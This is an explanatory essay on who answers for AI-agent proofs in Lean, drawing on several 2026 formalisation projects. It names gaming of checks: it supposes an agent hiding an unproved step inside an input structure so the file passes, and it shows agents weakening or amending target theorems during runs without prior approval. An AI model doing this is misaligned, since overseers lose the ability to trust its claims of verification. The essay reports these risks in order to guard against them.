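# Who answers for what in AI-assisted formal mathematics

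## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

Formal mathematics is the practice of writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The software that checks them is called a proof assistant. The first proof assistants, including Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath and Andrzej Trybulec's Mizar, date from the late 1960s and the 1970s. Formalisers, the people who translate mathematics into a proof assistant's language or direct that translation, have used later systems to verify the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres.

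AI agents, which are AI systems that search, write and revise proof code over many steps, have changed the scale of this work. In August 2026 three mathematicians who had worked with agents released 1,945,081 lines of proof code. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, say that reading a release of this size line by line is neither realistic nor meaningful as a test. Software can establish that the code proves some statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the theorem in the paper's title and whether the definitions suit anyone else's work. People also have to decide how to share the credit.

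### A theorem in two lines

Lean, the proof assistant that Chow and colleagues used, is also a programming language, and a theorem in it looks like a short piece of code:

```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2   -- the statement
  := by rfl                        -- the proof
#print axioms one_plus_one         -- a request for the axiom report
```

The text between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement, the exact claim that a checked proof establishes. Everything after the `:=` is the proof. Here the proof is a single tactic, a command that constructs a proof automatically. This tactic, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value. Lean expands the tactic into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a small core language, and passes it to the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each finished proof.

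Lean's kernel only checks proof terms, according to the language's reference manual, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but cannot make the kernel accept a wrong one. The lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put the kernel's length at a couple of thousand lines. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that its designers kept it small so that users can verify a proof without trusting the much larger body of code that helped produce it. Users can verify a proof from a language model in the same way.

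The third line of the example requests the axiom report, Lean's list of every unproved assumption on which a theorem depends, directly or through other results. The report for this theorem reads "does not depend on any axioms". Reports can differ between proofs of the same statement. In *Examples of distinct "axiom sets"*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Colboubrani (2025) proved the same equation with a different tactic, `norm_num`, and got a report that listed one axiom.

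Most mathematics in Lean draws on three standard axioms. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` selects an element from any nonempty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician treat related objects as a single object. An axiom report that lists only these normally indicates a finished proof. If part of a calculation is run through Lean's compiler, the report lists a further axiom, because the proof's correctness then depends on far more code than the kernel.

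Formalisers often sketch a long argument before filling it in, using Lean's `sorry` as a placeholder for missing proofs. The line `theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := sorry` compiles with a warning, because `sorry` uses the axiom `sorryAx`, which "can be used to prove anything", according to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*. A later theorem can depend on this one without containing `sorry` itself. The editor then shows the usual blue double check marks beside the later theorem, and the formaliser has to request the axiom report to find `sorryAx`. Axioms that formalisers add themselves work the same way. A formaliser can assume something false and derive 2 = 5 from it, and the kernel will accept the proof, but the report will list the false axiom by name.

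An axiom report covers one named theorem. Chow and colleagues warn against reading it as a certificate for a whole repository, where unrelated files may still contain gaps.

### What the check leaves open

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks for validity, ending with Comparator, a tool for proofs from untrusted sources. Every one of these checks presupposes that somebody has got the formal statement right. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the mathematics that its authors advertise, and the kernel has no access to what they advertise. In an example from the lecture notes, the kernel would accept a proof that every prime equal to 4 is odd, because no such prime exists.

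The kernel can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the July 2026 repair of a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Lean's developers judged that it opened no new line of attack, because such a program already had cruder methods available, and that it did not affect Comparator. The bug is still relevant to agents' work because the manual's advice on validation puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. The episode also shows that people answer even for the kernel, since they have to find and repair its faults.

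To judge whether a statement is faithful, a reader must usually also check the definitions it relies on. Even `1 + 1 = 2` depends on how Lean defines numbers and addition, and a theorem about curved spaces depends on long chains of definitions. Many of these come from Mathlib, the shared, community-reviewed library of formal mathematics for Lean. According to the lecture notes, Mathlib in July 2026 had 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors, in well over two million lines. The release by Chow and colleagues, which builds on Mathlib but is not part of it, is not much shorter.

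Code needs more than a valid proof to be accepted into mathlib. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires that new code pass automated tests, contain no `sorry` and be approved by a maintainer, who has authority to merge changes. Contributors must disclose any use of AI, and they must understand and vouch for everything they submit. As of March 2026, the guide says that AI-written code falls short of the library's standards "by a large margin". The standards it names are generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance, none of which the kernel checks.

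### What an agent does

An agent works mainly in a loop: a language model proposes a tactic or a whole proof, Lean runs it, and Lean returns either the remaining goals or an error message. The model uses this output for its next attempt. Wrong attempts take few resources and the kernel rejects them, so the model can be wrong very often and the agent can still succeed.

Long proofs also take a lot of work outside this loop. A person or a program must search Mathlib for existing results, split the theorem into smaller lemmas, test proposed lemmas for counterexamples and tidy the code afterwards. Chow and colleagues used agents for all of these tasks and for drafting parts of the paper. Their workflow separated mathematical direction from proof writing.

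In *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had one agent write the code in rounds while another reviewed it against the plan. They chose the model for the writing agent from five language models, based on how fast each was generating text. Choosing by speed is reasonable only if the code has to pass the same checks whichever model wrote it.

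### Three meanings of "own"

Owning a proof that an agent wrote can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean answering for the proof by defending it against doubts and correcting it if it is wrong. "Responsibility" below refers to this duty. It can also mean receiving credit, the recognition that comes with a name on a paper or a prize. In law, it means holding rights in the text, especially copyright.

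The top of a Mathlib file lists credit separately from copyright. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* prescribe a copyright line, a licence line and an "Authors" line, which names everyone who has made a significant contribution to the file. This distinction is familiar in open-source software. Google's *AUTHORS File*, guidance for the company's open-source projects, notes that contributors or their employers hold copyright by default, even if no one writes it down, and treats public credit as an addition that a contributor may reasonably want. An employer can therefore hold the copyright in a file while an employee gets the credit.

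Mathlib's contribution rules, not the two lines in the header, address who must act if a definition in the file turns out to be wrong. They require contributors to vouch for what they submit, whoever typed the code. A formaliser can answer for a proof without having written any of it, and can deserve credit for choosing a good definition even when an agent wrote everything that follows from it.

### The division that Chow, Liao and Qin propose

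Chow and colleagues formalised a theorem that Richard Hamilton proved in 1982. It concerns closed three-manifolds, which are spaces that are finite in extent, have no boundary, and look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. If such a space is connected and has positive Ricci curvature, a kind of averaged curvature, it also admits a geometry with the same positive curvature everywhere, as on a sphere. The axiom report for the Lean version lists only the three standard axioms.

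The three authors take responsibility for the target theorem, the definitions, the conventions (such as the sign in a formula for curvature), the route of the proof and the results they import. They also take responsibility for ensuring that each signature, meaning a declaration's hypotheses and conclusion without its proof, expresses the mathematics that the paper describes. They review which declarations are fit to serve as public interfaces, meaning the definitions and theorem signatures that later work uses without looking at the proofs behind them. The kernel checks each finished proof term by the same rules, whether a person, an agent or both wrote it. The table lists these human responsibilities beside the tasks that agents can take on and the checks that Lean can run.

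| Item | Who may propose it | What software can check | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target theorem | Authors | That the statement is well formed and the proof establishes it | Authors |
| Definitions | Authors or agents | That they are well formed, not that they fit the intended geometry | Authors |
| Conventions | Authors or agents | That the code compiles under them | Authors |
| Route of the proof | Authors, with suggestions from agents | That the intermediate results together imply the theorem | Authors |
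| Imported results | Authors or agents | Their exact statements and the axioms behind them | Authors |
| Match between formal signatures and prose | Authors; agents may draft explanations and look for counterexamples | Only whether a proposed counterexample is valid | Authors |
| Public interfaces | Authors or agents | That they compile, not that they are general or convenient | Authors |
| Proof terms | Authors or agents | Every step | Authors |

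The last column is the same in every row, even for the proof terms, where the check is complete. The authors do not include proofs in the list above, but in their disclosure of AI use they retain responsibility for "the statements, proofs, status classifications, citations, and exposition". This is consistent with the role they give the kernel, since it can reject a proof but cannot withdraw a paper or write to the people who relied on it.

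The second column is looser than the fourth because proposing something does not mean answering for it. The lecture notes describe another project, a Lean formalisation of a paper that builds every elementary function from one binary operation. A language model recommended the overall architecture and an approach to one awkward function, while the person in charge decided the scope and what entered the repository. The notes call the kernel the only criterion of acceptance and add that it is not meant to judge whether a result is interesting. This division of work is close to the one in the Hamilton project, though here too the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method.

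Interfaces show most clearly why checking that code compiles does not fulfil the duty. Agents in the Hamilton project completed a specialised theorem on the short-time existence of the flow, the evolving geometry on which the argument rests. The kernel accepted the internal results behind it, but some have signatures so tied to details of the construction that the authors decline to present them as general theorems.

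In the later geometrization paper, Liao and colleagues hold human authors responsible for a shorter list of things: the intended theorem statements, the mathematical interpretation and the final claims of verification. They don't separately mention the route or the interfaces. The list may be shorter only because the paper is much shorter, but it suggests that the faithfulness of the statement is the least disputable part of the duty, and that responsibility for interfaces is easier to leave out.

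Chow and colleagues present their list as good practice in their own project. They say their protocol changed during the work, and they do not claim that every earlier agent run followed the current rules. The list therefore sets a standard, and judging how well people meet it requires evidence from actual projects, including the mistakes reviewers have found in them.

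## Who chooses the theorem and the route to its proof

Chow and colleagues accept responsibility for choosing the theorem and the route to its proof, both of which come before any proof code. A route is the sequence of main results that leads to a theorem, and one theorem can have several. Hamilton's own proof uses a normalised version of the Ricci flow, an equation that changes the geometry of a space according to its curvature, and shows that the flow converges. Chow and colleagues chose a later route. They follow the flow until the curvature becomes unbounded, magnify the space around points where the curvature is very large, and show that the magnified spaces approach one of constant curvature. This route needs a theorem of Grigori Perelman's and a compactness theorem that Hamilton did not use. Both routes end in the same formal statement, so the kernel would accept a proof by either.

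Someone who picks a famous theorem must still decide exactly how to state it. In their version of Thurston's geometrization conjecture, Liao and colleagues state that every connected, closed, oriented three-manifold splits into pieces that each carry one of eight standard geometries. They note in the paper that they do not claim the splitting is unique or uses as few cuts as possible, so readers can see which version they chose.

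### Three tiers of agents

A workflow has to apply these choices across a very large number of smaller steps. The Hamilton project's workflow uses auto-formalizing-skills, a package of written instructions for language models that the authors developed during the project. One command starts a proof attempt on a named theorem, another starts a search for faulty statements, and a third saves an unfinished run so that a later run can continue it.

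Each proof attempt has three tiers. The leader, at the top, controls the main theorem, the route to its proof, the conventions and the decisions that require an author's review. A long-lived orchestrator tracks which statements still need proofs, hands bounded tasks to short-lived workers, compares the work they return with the repository and saves its own progress to disk. Among the workers, a prover attempts one proof, a researcher looks for existing results in the project and in Mathlib, and a refuter tries to show that a proposed statement is false or empty.

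The leader appears to be an agent as well, since Chow and colleagues explain how it recovers its state from files after context compaction, the automatic shortening of a model's working text when it grows too long. It reads summaries of the mathematical route instead of the raw proof logs, so that technical detail does not crowd out the overall plan. Its position gives it no authority over correctness. Chow and colleagues call the arrangement "a division of context, not a hierarchy of trust", and the orchestrator has to compare every worker's report with the source code and Lean's output.

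The authors are therefore outside all three tiers and become involved when a decision reaches them. How much they direct depends on whether the leader recognises which decisions need an author, and they do not report how many decisions reached them. Their description of the workflow covers only the current protocol, and they do not claim that every earlier run followed it.

### From the theorem down to its lemmas

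An agent starts with the formal statement of the headline theorem and tries to prove it directly. If a prerequisite is missing, the agent drafts the proof anyway and leaves a hole where the missing result belongs. Lean displays the proposition that would fill the hole. The agent turns it into a separate named statement, the child of the theorem that needs it, and gives it a `sorry` in place of a proof. Once Lean accepts the parent's proof with the child in place, the agents treat the child in the same way.

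A small example shows how much this establishes:

```lean
theorem child (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n := sorry

theorem parent (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) :=
  dvd_mul_of_dvd_left (child n) (n + 1)
```

The parent is the true statement that n(n + 1) is always even. Its proof relies on the child, the statement that every natural number is even. Lean accepts the step from child to parent and warns only about the `sorry`. But no agent can replace the `sorry` with a proof, because the child is false for n = 3. The agents would have to return to the parent and draft a different argument, for instance from the fact that either n or n + 1 is even.

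Chow and colleagues therefore distinguish two certificates: a parent that compiles, which shows that its children together imply it, and a proof of each child, which shows that the children are true. A project can have compiling parents at every level and still lack a proof, because one false child at the bottom leaves everything above it unproved. The descent ends when every statement the headline theorem depends on has a complete proof.

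The theorem on short-time existence went through this process. It states that the Ricci flow can start from any smooth geometry on a closed space and run for at least a short time. The top-level proof needs four things:

- a solution to a related equation, the Ricci–DeTurck equation, which is easier to solve;
- a smooth family of transformations that turns this solution into a Ricci flow;
- the fact that curvature behaves correctly under such transformations;
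- a proof that the equation also holds at the starting moment.

The Ricci–DeTurck solution then has its own subgoals, including estimates for the nonlinear part of the equation and a proof that the solution is smooth to every order. A specialist would recognise the upper level as a standard argument. Further down, the statements depend more and more on how the agents built the proof above them.

The protocol keeps each child statement only as strong as its parent requires. Chow and colleagues found that this avoids several common mistakes, such as demanding an estimate at every point when the argument supplies only an integrated one, or claiming a result over a longer time interval than the hypotheses control. The restriction also makes the child harder to reuse, because a statement just strong enough for one proof may not work in any other.

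Whoever drafts the parent's proof chooses the route at that level, and in this project agents usually do the drafting. The agent then reads the children off from what is missing, but Lean does not choose them, because what is missing depends on the draft. In the example above, one draft requires a proof that n is even, and another requires a proof that n or n + 1 is even.

When Chow and colleagues audited the finished proof of short-time existence, they found that it never calls the repository's general existence theorem for a broad class of equations and relies instead on a more specialised construction. They report correcting "a tempting but false description of the proof route", namely that it applies the general theorem. They deserve credit for checking, but the audit also suggests that, at this level of detail, they learned part of the route from the code instead of prescribing it.

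### Where people can step in

Other projects let people intervene at different points. In the geometrization project, the builder agent and its reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, work in a variant of the "Ralph" loop. According to *Loop Engineering* (2026), Geoffrey Huntley published this technique in July 2025 as a one-line program that repeatedly feeds a coding agent the same prompt. Each round of the project's loop records progress and the proofs still missing. Liao and colleagues say the workflow retains human control, but they do not explain who writes the plan or when a person may change it. *Loop Engineering* says a well-engineered loop defines, among other things, when people should intervene, and by that standard the description is incomplete.

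#### Between runs

In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people supply a mathematical paper and a file of target statements, and agents do everything else until the run ends. One agent writes a blueprint, a Lean file that contains all the definitions and statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Another compares the formal targets with the supplied target statements. Worker agents then prove the remaining statements in parallel. Each works on only one statement, which it may not alter. If a statement appears faulty, the worker files a report, and a repair agent, which may edit the whole blueprint, responds to it.

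In three autonomous runs, the system proved seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Agents chose the other 251 of the 258 lemmas and theorems it proved, and they wrote 96 definitions. Much of the mathematical direction had come from AI before the formalisation began. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had autonomously solved the main case of one paper, and output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had suggested the method of the other. Zhang and colleagues chose the papers partly because people particularly want to check proofs that AI discovered.

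The researchers themselves intervened between runs. In the logs from early attempts, they noticed that the agents strongly favored automated tactics that search for a proof unaided. They had switched off Lean's limit on such searches, so a single search could stall the work until a cruder timeout stopped the whole build. They restored a limit and gave the workers instructions for writing more direct proofs. The three final runs cost between $189 and $624 each in model use, so changing the system and starting again is a practical way to intervene. This lets people direct how the agents prove things but gives them little say over which lemmas the agents prove.

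During a run, the agents can change even the theorem they are trying to prove. In one case, the formal version of a bound on an infinite sum also held for divergent sums, because Lean assigns them the value zero. An agent reported the problem, and the repair agent added a convergence condition to the theorem. The repair agent may also fill gaps in the source paper's argument with its own reasoning. In another case, the agents first tried a simpler argument than the paper's, found that it depended on a false inequality, and returned to the paper's route. These repairs were sensible, and people learned of them afterwards from the record.

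#### Between invocations

In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the experts shaped the plan more directly. A Lean expert and a mathematician worked with an agent that combined Anthropic's Claude Code with tools for Lean. Together they formalised a paper the mathematician had co-written on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound the integral of a product of functions in terms of the size of each function. The two experts guided the work by writing hints and editing the blueprint, here a planning document that listed definitions and lemmas with their dependencies.

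The team produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks of intermittent work. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own, and it sometimes split an argument into finer lemmas than the blueprint did. Human effort mattered at some sticking points. The agent failed completely on one proof because of a conversion between real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, and it succeeded only after the team revised the workflow to handle such conversions in advance.

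The agent also rewrote statements it found to be false. One lemma covered zero-dimensional spaces, where the inequality fails unless a parameter β equals zero. The agent added β = 0 as a hypothesis and left a comment explaining why. The main theorem that Liu and colleagues print excludes dimension zero, so this change does not weaken it. In general, though, when a lemma gains a hypothesis, any proof that uses the lemma must show that the hypothesis holds. If it cannot, the condition can move up the proof until it becomes a hypothesis of the theorem itself. Liu and colleagues present autonomous revision as an advance over earlier systems. When they published, experts were still simplifying the full code, so the evidence for their account of the collaboration is their own description and a few printed examples.

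#### During a run

Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, object that designs of this kind involve the mathematician only at the start and end of the process. While the agent in their system is working, a person can edit the current proof, rewrite a statement in the blueprint, refuse a proposed action or change the strategy in a chat window.

In one test, an AI agent worked on a theorem about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. A partition can be drawn as rows of dots, and the largest square of dots that fits in the corner is its Durfee square. Sorting partitions by the size of this square gives a formula for the generating function, the power series whose coefficients count the partitions of each number. A mathematician outlined the argument in a few informal messages, and the agent produced a complete Lean proof over three sessions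 with 38 sub-agent invocations.

The mathematician sent 28 messages, one of which made a substantive correction. Most of the others confirmed a definition or an approach that the agent had proposed. The count is a poor measure of how much direction the work needed, because the mathematician deliberately supplied little mathematical content in order to see what the agent could do. A short message could also have a large effect. Early on, the agent asked whether to use Mathlib's existing definition of a partition, and the mathematician's six-word reply settled the question for the whole development.

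The correction concerned the theorem itself. The agent proposed to prove that the generating function equals a series whose coefficients count Durfee decompositions. The mathematician replied that this was "a valid statement, but not what we're after" and repeated the explicit formula from an earlier message. In the body of the paper, Patel and colleagues describe what is probably the same error as a sub-agent's proof of a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma. Lean could have accepted a proof of the agent's version, so only someone who knew the purpose of the project could have caught the mistake.

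Patel and colleagues also construct a small example in which a paper's author chooses the repair. The draft claims that if d divides n, then d is at most n. The agent finds that this fails for n = 0, since every number divides zero, and the run ends with the result "disproved". The author then adds the condition that n is at least 1. The agent in the Brascamp–Lieb project also added a missing condition, but without waiting for a person to choose it.

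| Project | What people supply | When people can intervene | Who writes the intermediate statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's theorem, Chow and colleagues | Theorem, conventions and main route | When the leader refers a decision to them | Mostly agents, from the needs of the parent proof |
| Geometrization, Liao and colleagues | Intended theorem statements | Not specified | Not specified; a builder agent develops the code |
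| Erdős problems, Zhang and colleagues | Source papers and target statements | Between runs, by redesigning the system | Agents |
| Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, Liu and colleagues | Source paper, hints and blueprint edits | Between invocations of the agent | Agent and experts |
| Durfee squares, Patel and colleagues | Outline of the proof in chat messages | At any time during a run | Agent, with confirmation of core definitions |

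The table compares opportunities to intervene, which people may or may not use. The projects also differ in difficulty and in the models they used, so their results cannot show which arrangement gives people the most effective control.

### What formalisers want, and what they do

Patel and colleagues justify their design by citing evidence that mathematicians want to keep control. The evidence comes from *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey and a separate user study. Both took place in 2025, before agentic coding tools became widely popular.

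The survey was open from 27 October to 25 November 2025. The researchers recruited through the social network X, mathematics departments' mailing lists and professors who teach Lean. Forty people responded. The researchers removed nine who had no experience of formalisation or gave no substantial answers. That left 31 people, 27 of whom gave a usable answer about the workflows they wanted. Several of the researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories, compared their decisions and settled the differences by discussion. They acknowledge that they sometimes had to guess what a respondent meant.

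Of the 27 people, 18 (66.7%) wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control while using AI, and another 4 (14.8%) never wanted to use AI at all. The researchers combine these groups and report that 81.7% preferred full or partial human control, although 22 of 27 is 81.5%. The 66.7% figure is more useful for the question of who directs the agents, because the combined figure includes people who don't want to use agents at all.

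Respondents wanted automation as well as control. 70.3% wanted to automate core parts of formalisation, and 40.7% mentioned using AI to discover proofs. Collins and colleagues also report that 33.3% wanted AI to automate every aspect of formalisation. They describe this as a share of the respondents who mentioned AI in formalisation, but if that group is the 19 people behind the 70.3%, no whole number of them makes 33.3%. The figure may instead be a share of everyone who answered, since nine of those 27 people would make 33.3%.

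A sample like this can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the view is. People who answer a survey about AI in formalisation probably care more about the subject than those who ignore it, and recruiting through X and Lean courses favours people already in touch with the community. Even if the 27 had been a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the 66.7% would run from about 48% to 81%. One question asked where respondents would not want AI tools, which invited them to name something they would keep for themselves.

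The user study, which ran from May to August 2025, shows behaviour directly but on a smaller scale. Seven participants each received six problems with written proofs and formalised both the statements and the proofs. They could use any AI tools for three of the problems and none for the other three. Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct formalisation by about 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) and had no clear effect on the time taken.

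Participants recorded their screens, and the researchers watched a selection of the 80 hours of video. They saw three ways of working:

- Five people did most of the formalising themselves and used AI for light completion or to find lemmas.
- One relied heavily on AI and edited its output only occasionally. In one session this participant asked a tool eight times in five minutes to finish the code and accepted seven of the results unchanged.
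- One used nine tools over the course of the study and supervised them closely. On one problem this participant deleted most of the generated code and wrote a simpler proof largely unaided.

Most participants kept control, as the survey would suggest, but they kept more of it than the survey respondents asked for. Respondents wanted to set the strategy and hand over the mechanical work, while five of the seven participants did much of the mechanical work too. Unreliable tools may explain this. In the survey, 73.3% of those who used AI sometimes or always complained that it was unreliable, and a person who has to check every suggestion may find it quicker to write the proof themselves. The study cannot separate a wish for control from distrust of the tools available in mid-2025.

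Collins and colleagues recruited separate groups for the survey and the user study, so they cannot show whether individuals acted on their stated preferences. They also supplied the problems, so participants did not choose which theorems to prove. Participants could follow the written proof or develop their own, but only on problems with short formal proofs. Their choices are some evidence of how people work with early tools, but very little evidence of who directs a project in which agents run for hours and invent hundreds of lemmas.

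### Do people keep the direction?

There is a good argument that people can leave the intermediate statements to agents and still control the result. The meaning of a Lean theorem depends on its statement and the definitions the statement uses, not on the lemmas in its proof. If people have fixed the statement and those definitions, the finished theorem will still be the one they asked for, even if an agent chooses clumsy lemmas or takes a needlessly long route.

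The argument holds only while the statement and its definitions stay fixed. In LeanMarathon, agents wrote the definitions and amended formal targets during a run, and an agent was also assigned to check whether the targets still matched the authors' intentions. Patel and colleagues cite another LeanMarathon run whose output passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically; Mathlib lacked the theory needed for its subject. People who supply a target in ordinary mathematical language choose the theorem they want, but they still have to read the formal statement to find out whether it expresses that theorem.

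Control over the route is harder to keep, because the route consists of the intermediate statements. In the Hamilton project, the authors chose the main stages and agents filled in the levels below. At those lower levels, the audit found that a plausible description of the proof was wrong. LeanMarathon automatically compares the dependencies cited in its written explanations with those used in the Lean proofs, and rejects any mismatch. This keeps the explanations up to date, but agents may rewrite them, so a match does not show that either the explanations or the proofs follow the plan in the source paper.

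Whether the route matters depends on what people claim for the result. Someone who only wants to know that a theorem is true can accept any valid route. Liao and colleagues claim more, because their title describes a formalisation of the Hamilton–Perelman proof. The kernel would accept a proof of the same statement by entirely different means, so its acceptance cannot show that the formalisation follows Hamilton and Perelman's route. Liao and colleagues have to show that themselves by tracing which results the finished proof uses, as Chow and colleagues did for short-time existence.

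## Checked theorems that say the wrong thing

Tracing the route of a proof does not establish whether it proves the intended theorem. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for an unfaithful statement that Lean accepts. People can make the same mistake by hand, although the term suggests a fault peculiar to language models. In one case below, the mistake may go back to Erdős.

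### Five ways to miss the intended claim

The fault can lie in a statement's hypotheses, a condition that its author left out, the library's conventions, a definition or the input to the theorem. One line of Lean can show each of the first three. The keyword `example` introduces an unnamed theorem.

```lean
-- Nothing satisfies the hypothesis
example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 37 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)

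-- A condition is missing
example : ∃ x y : ℕ, x ^ 2 = 2 * y ^ 2 := ⟨0, 0, by norm_num⟩

-- A library convention supplies the value
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
```

No natural number is less than zero, so any conclusion follows from the first hypothesis. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a long theorem the conflicting hypotheses may be in separate definitions. A theorem can also rest on an assumption that nobody has shown to be satisfiable. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example from the project on elementary functions. Some corollaries there require a property called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, but the project provides nothing that has it. The notes describe these corollaries as sound but potentially vacuous, and the project labels them honestly.

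The second example claims that one square is twice another, which is trivially true because y can be zero. If y had to be positive, the claim would be false, because it would imply that √2 is rational. A missing condition can also make a general claim false, and an agent may then prove the claim's negation and report that it has refuted a conjecture.

The third kind of error arises because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type. Mathlib therefore assigns values where mathematicians leave an expression undefined. Division by zero gives zero, the logarithm of zero is zero, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. These conventions are harmless to someone who remembers them, but they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a paper. Number types cause similar trouble. Yanahama and Sannai point out that if an AI system omits a type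 annotation, Lean treats 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder and gives 1.

The other two kinds of error take a little more code:

```lean
-- A definition weaker than its name
def IsPrimeNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
example : IsPrimeNumber 1 := fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)

-- An input that already contains the conclusion
structure NumberWithEvenSquare where
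  n : ℕ
  square_even : Even (n ^ 2)
  root_even : Even n

theorem even_of_even_square (s : NumberWithEvenSquare) : Even s.n :=
  s.root_even
```

If a formal definition of a prime omits the requirement that it be at least 2, then 1 counts as prime. A theorem stating that a prime with some property exists could then be proved using 1 as the example. The theorem's statement would look correct, so a reader would have to check the definition to find the error.

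The last example is a case of semantic circularity. A structure in Lean bundles objects with facts about them. The one here contains a number, the fact that its square is even and the fact that the number is even. The theorem is named after the elementary result that if a number's square is even, so is the number, but its proof merely reads off the last of these facts. The kernel is correct to accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from the input.

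An axiom report does not reveal this problem, because the disputed fact is a hypothesis, not an axiom. An agent that cannot prove a hard step could therefore move it into an input structure and return a file with no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. Chow and colleagues make the related point that using an axiom, a placeholder or an outside proof program in place of a missing argument moves the unverified mathematics somewhere else without verifying it. A reader who suspects circularity can ask what someone would have to prove to supply the input.

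### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero included

Fermat's Last Theorem states that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean's type of natural numbers, ℕ, starts at zero. A formaliser who writes ℕ for "whole numbers" and forgets the word "positive" produces a false statement, and Lean will accept a proof of its negation:

```lean
theorem not_fermat :
    ¬ ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
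  intro h
  exact h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the general statement and calls it `h`. It then sets n to 3 and the other three numbers to zero. The first `norm_num` proves that 2 is less than 3, and the second proves that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts `h`. The same argument works for every n greater than 2, because 0ⁿ is zero. This does not refute Fermat's Last Theorem, although the name of the checked theorem might suggest that it does.

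The repair is to add the missing conditions:

```lean
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The condition on c is redundant, because cⁿ must be positive if a and b are, but it keeps the formal statement close to the usual wording. The conditions on a and b are both necessary. Excluding only the counterexample Lean found, where all three numbers are zero, would leave the statement false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

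A repair can also exclude too much. Suppose an agent replaces the three positivity conditions with the single hypothesis `c < a`. This removes every counterexample, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, because aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ. But any solution to Fermat's equation in positive numbers would have c larger than a, so the new theorem excludes every case that made the problem hard.

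The length of a proof does not protect against such errors. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. To find out whether the theorem excludes zero, a reader has to check its statement, which needs only one line.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Bastounis and colleagues focus mainly on a different mismatch, in which the headline theorem is right but the formal proof differs from the written one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether their smooth solutions in three dimensions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can do so in finite time. According to the company, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, its agents reached the result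 after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In one, an AI system receives a faithful formal theorem and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate every definition, statement and argument in the text without changing the meaning. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct.

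In one example, a user asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write in Lean a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, so Lean's acceptance gave no sign that the user's argument was wrong.

They report two discrepancies of this kind in OpenAI's work. One concerns an operator N that differentiates a function on a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in a fixed direction. For a function F, OpenAI's paper bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5 to reach the same conclusion. Both proofs break the functions into waves of different frequencies, and inverting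 N weakens the bound by one power of the frequency. In the paper, the remaining terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just enough for their sum to converge. The Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

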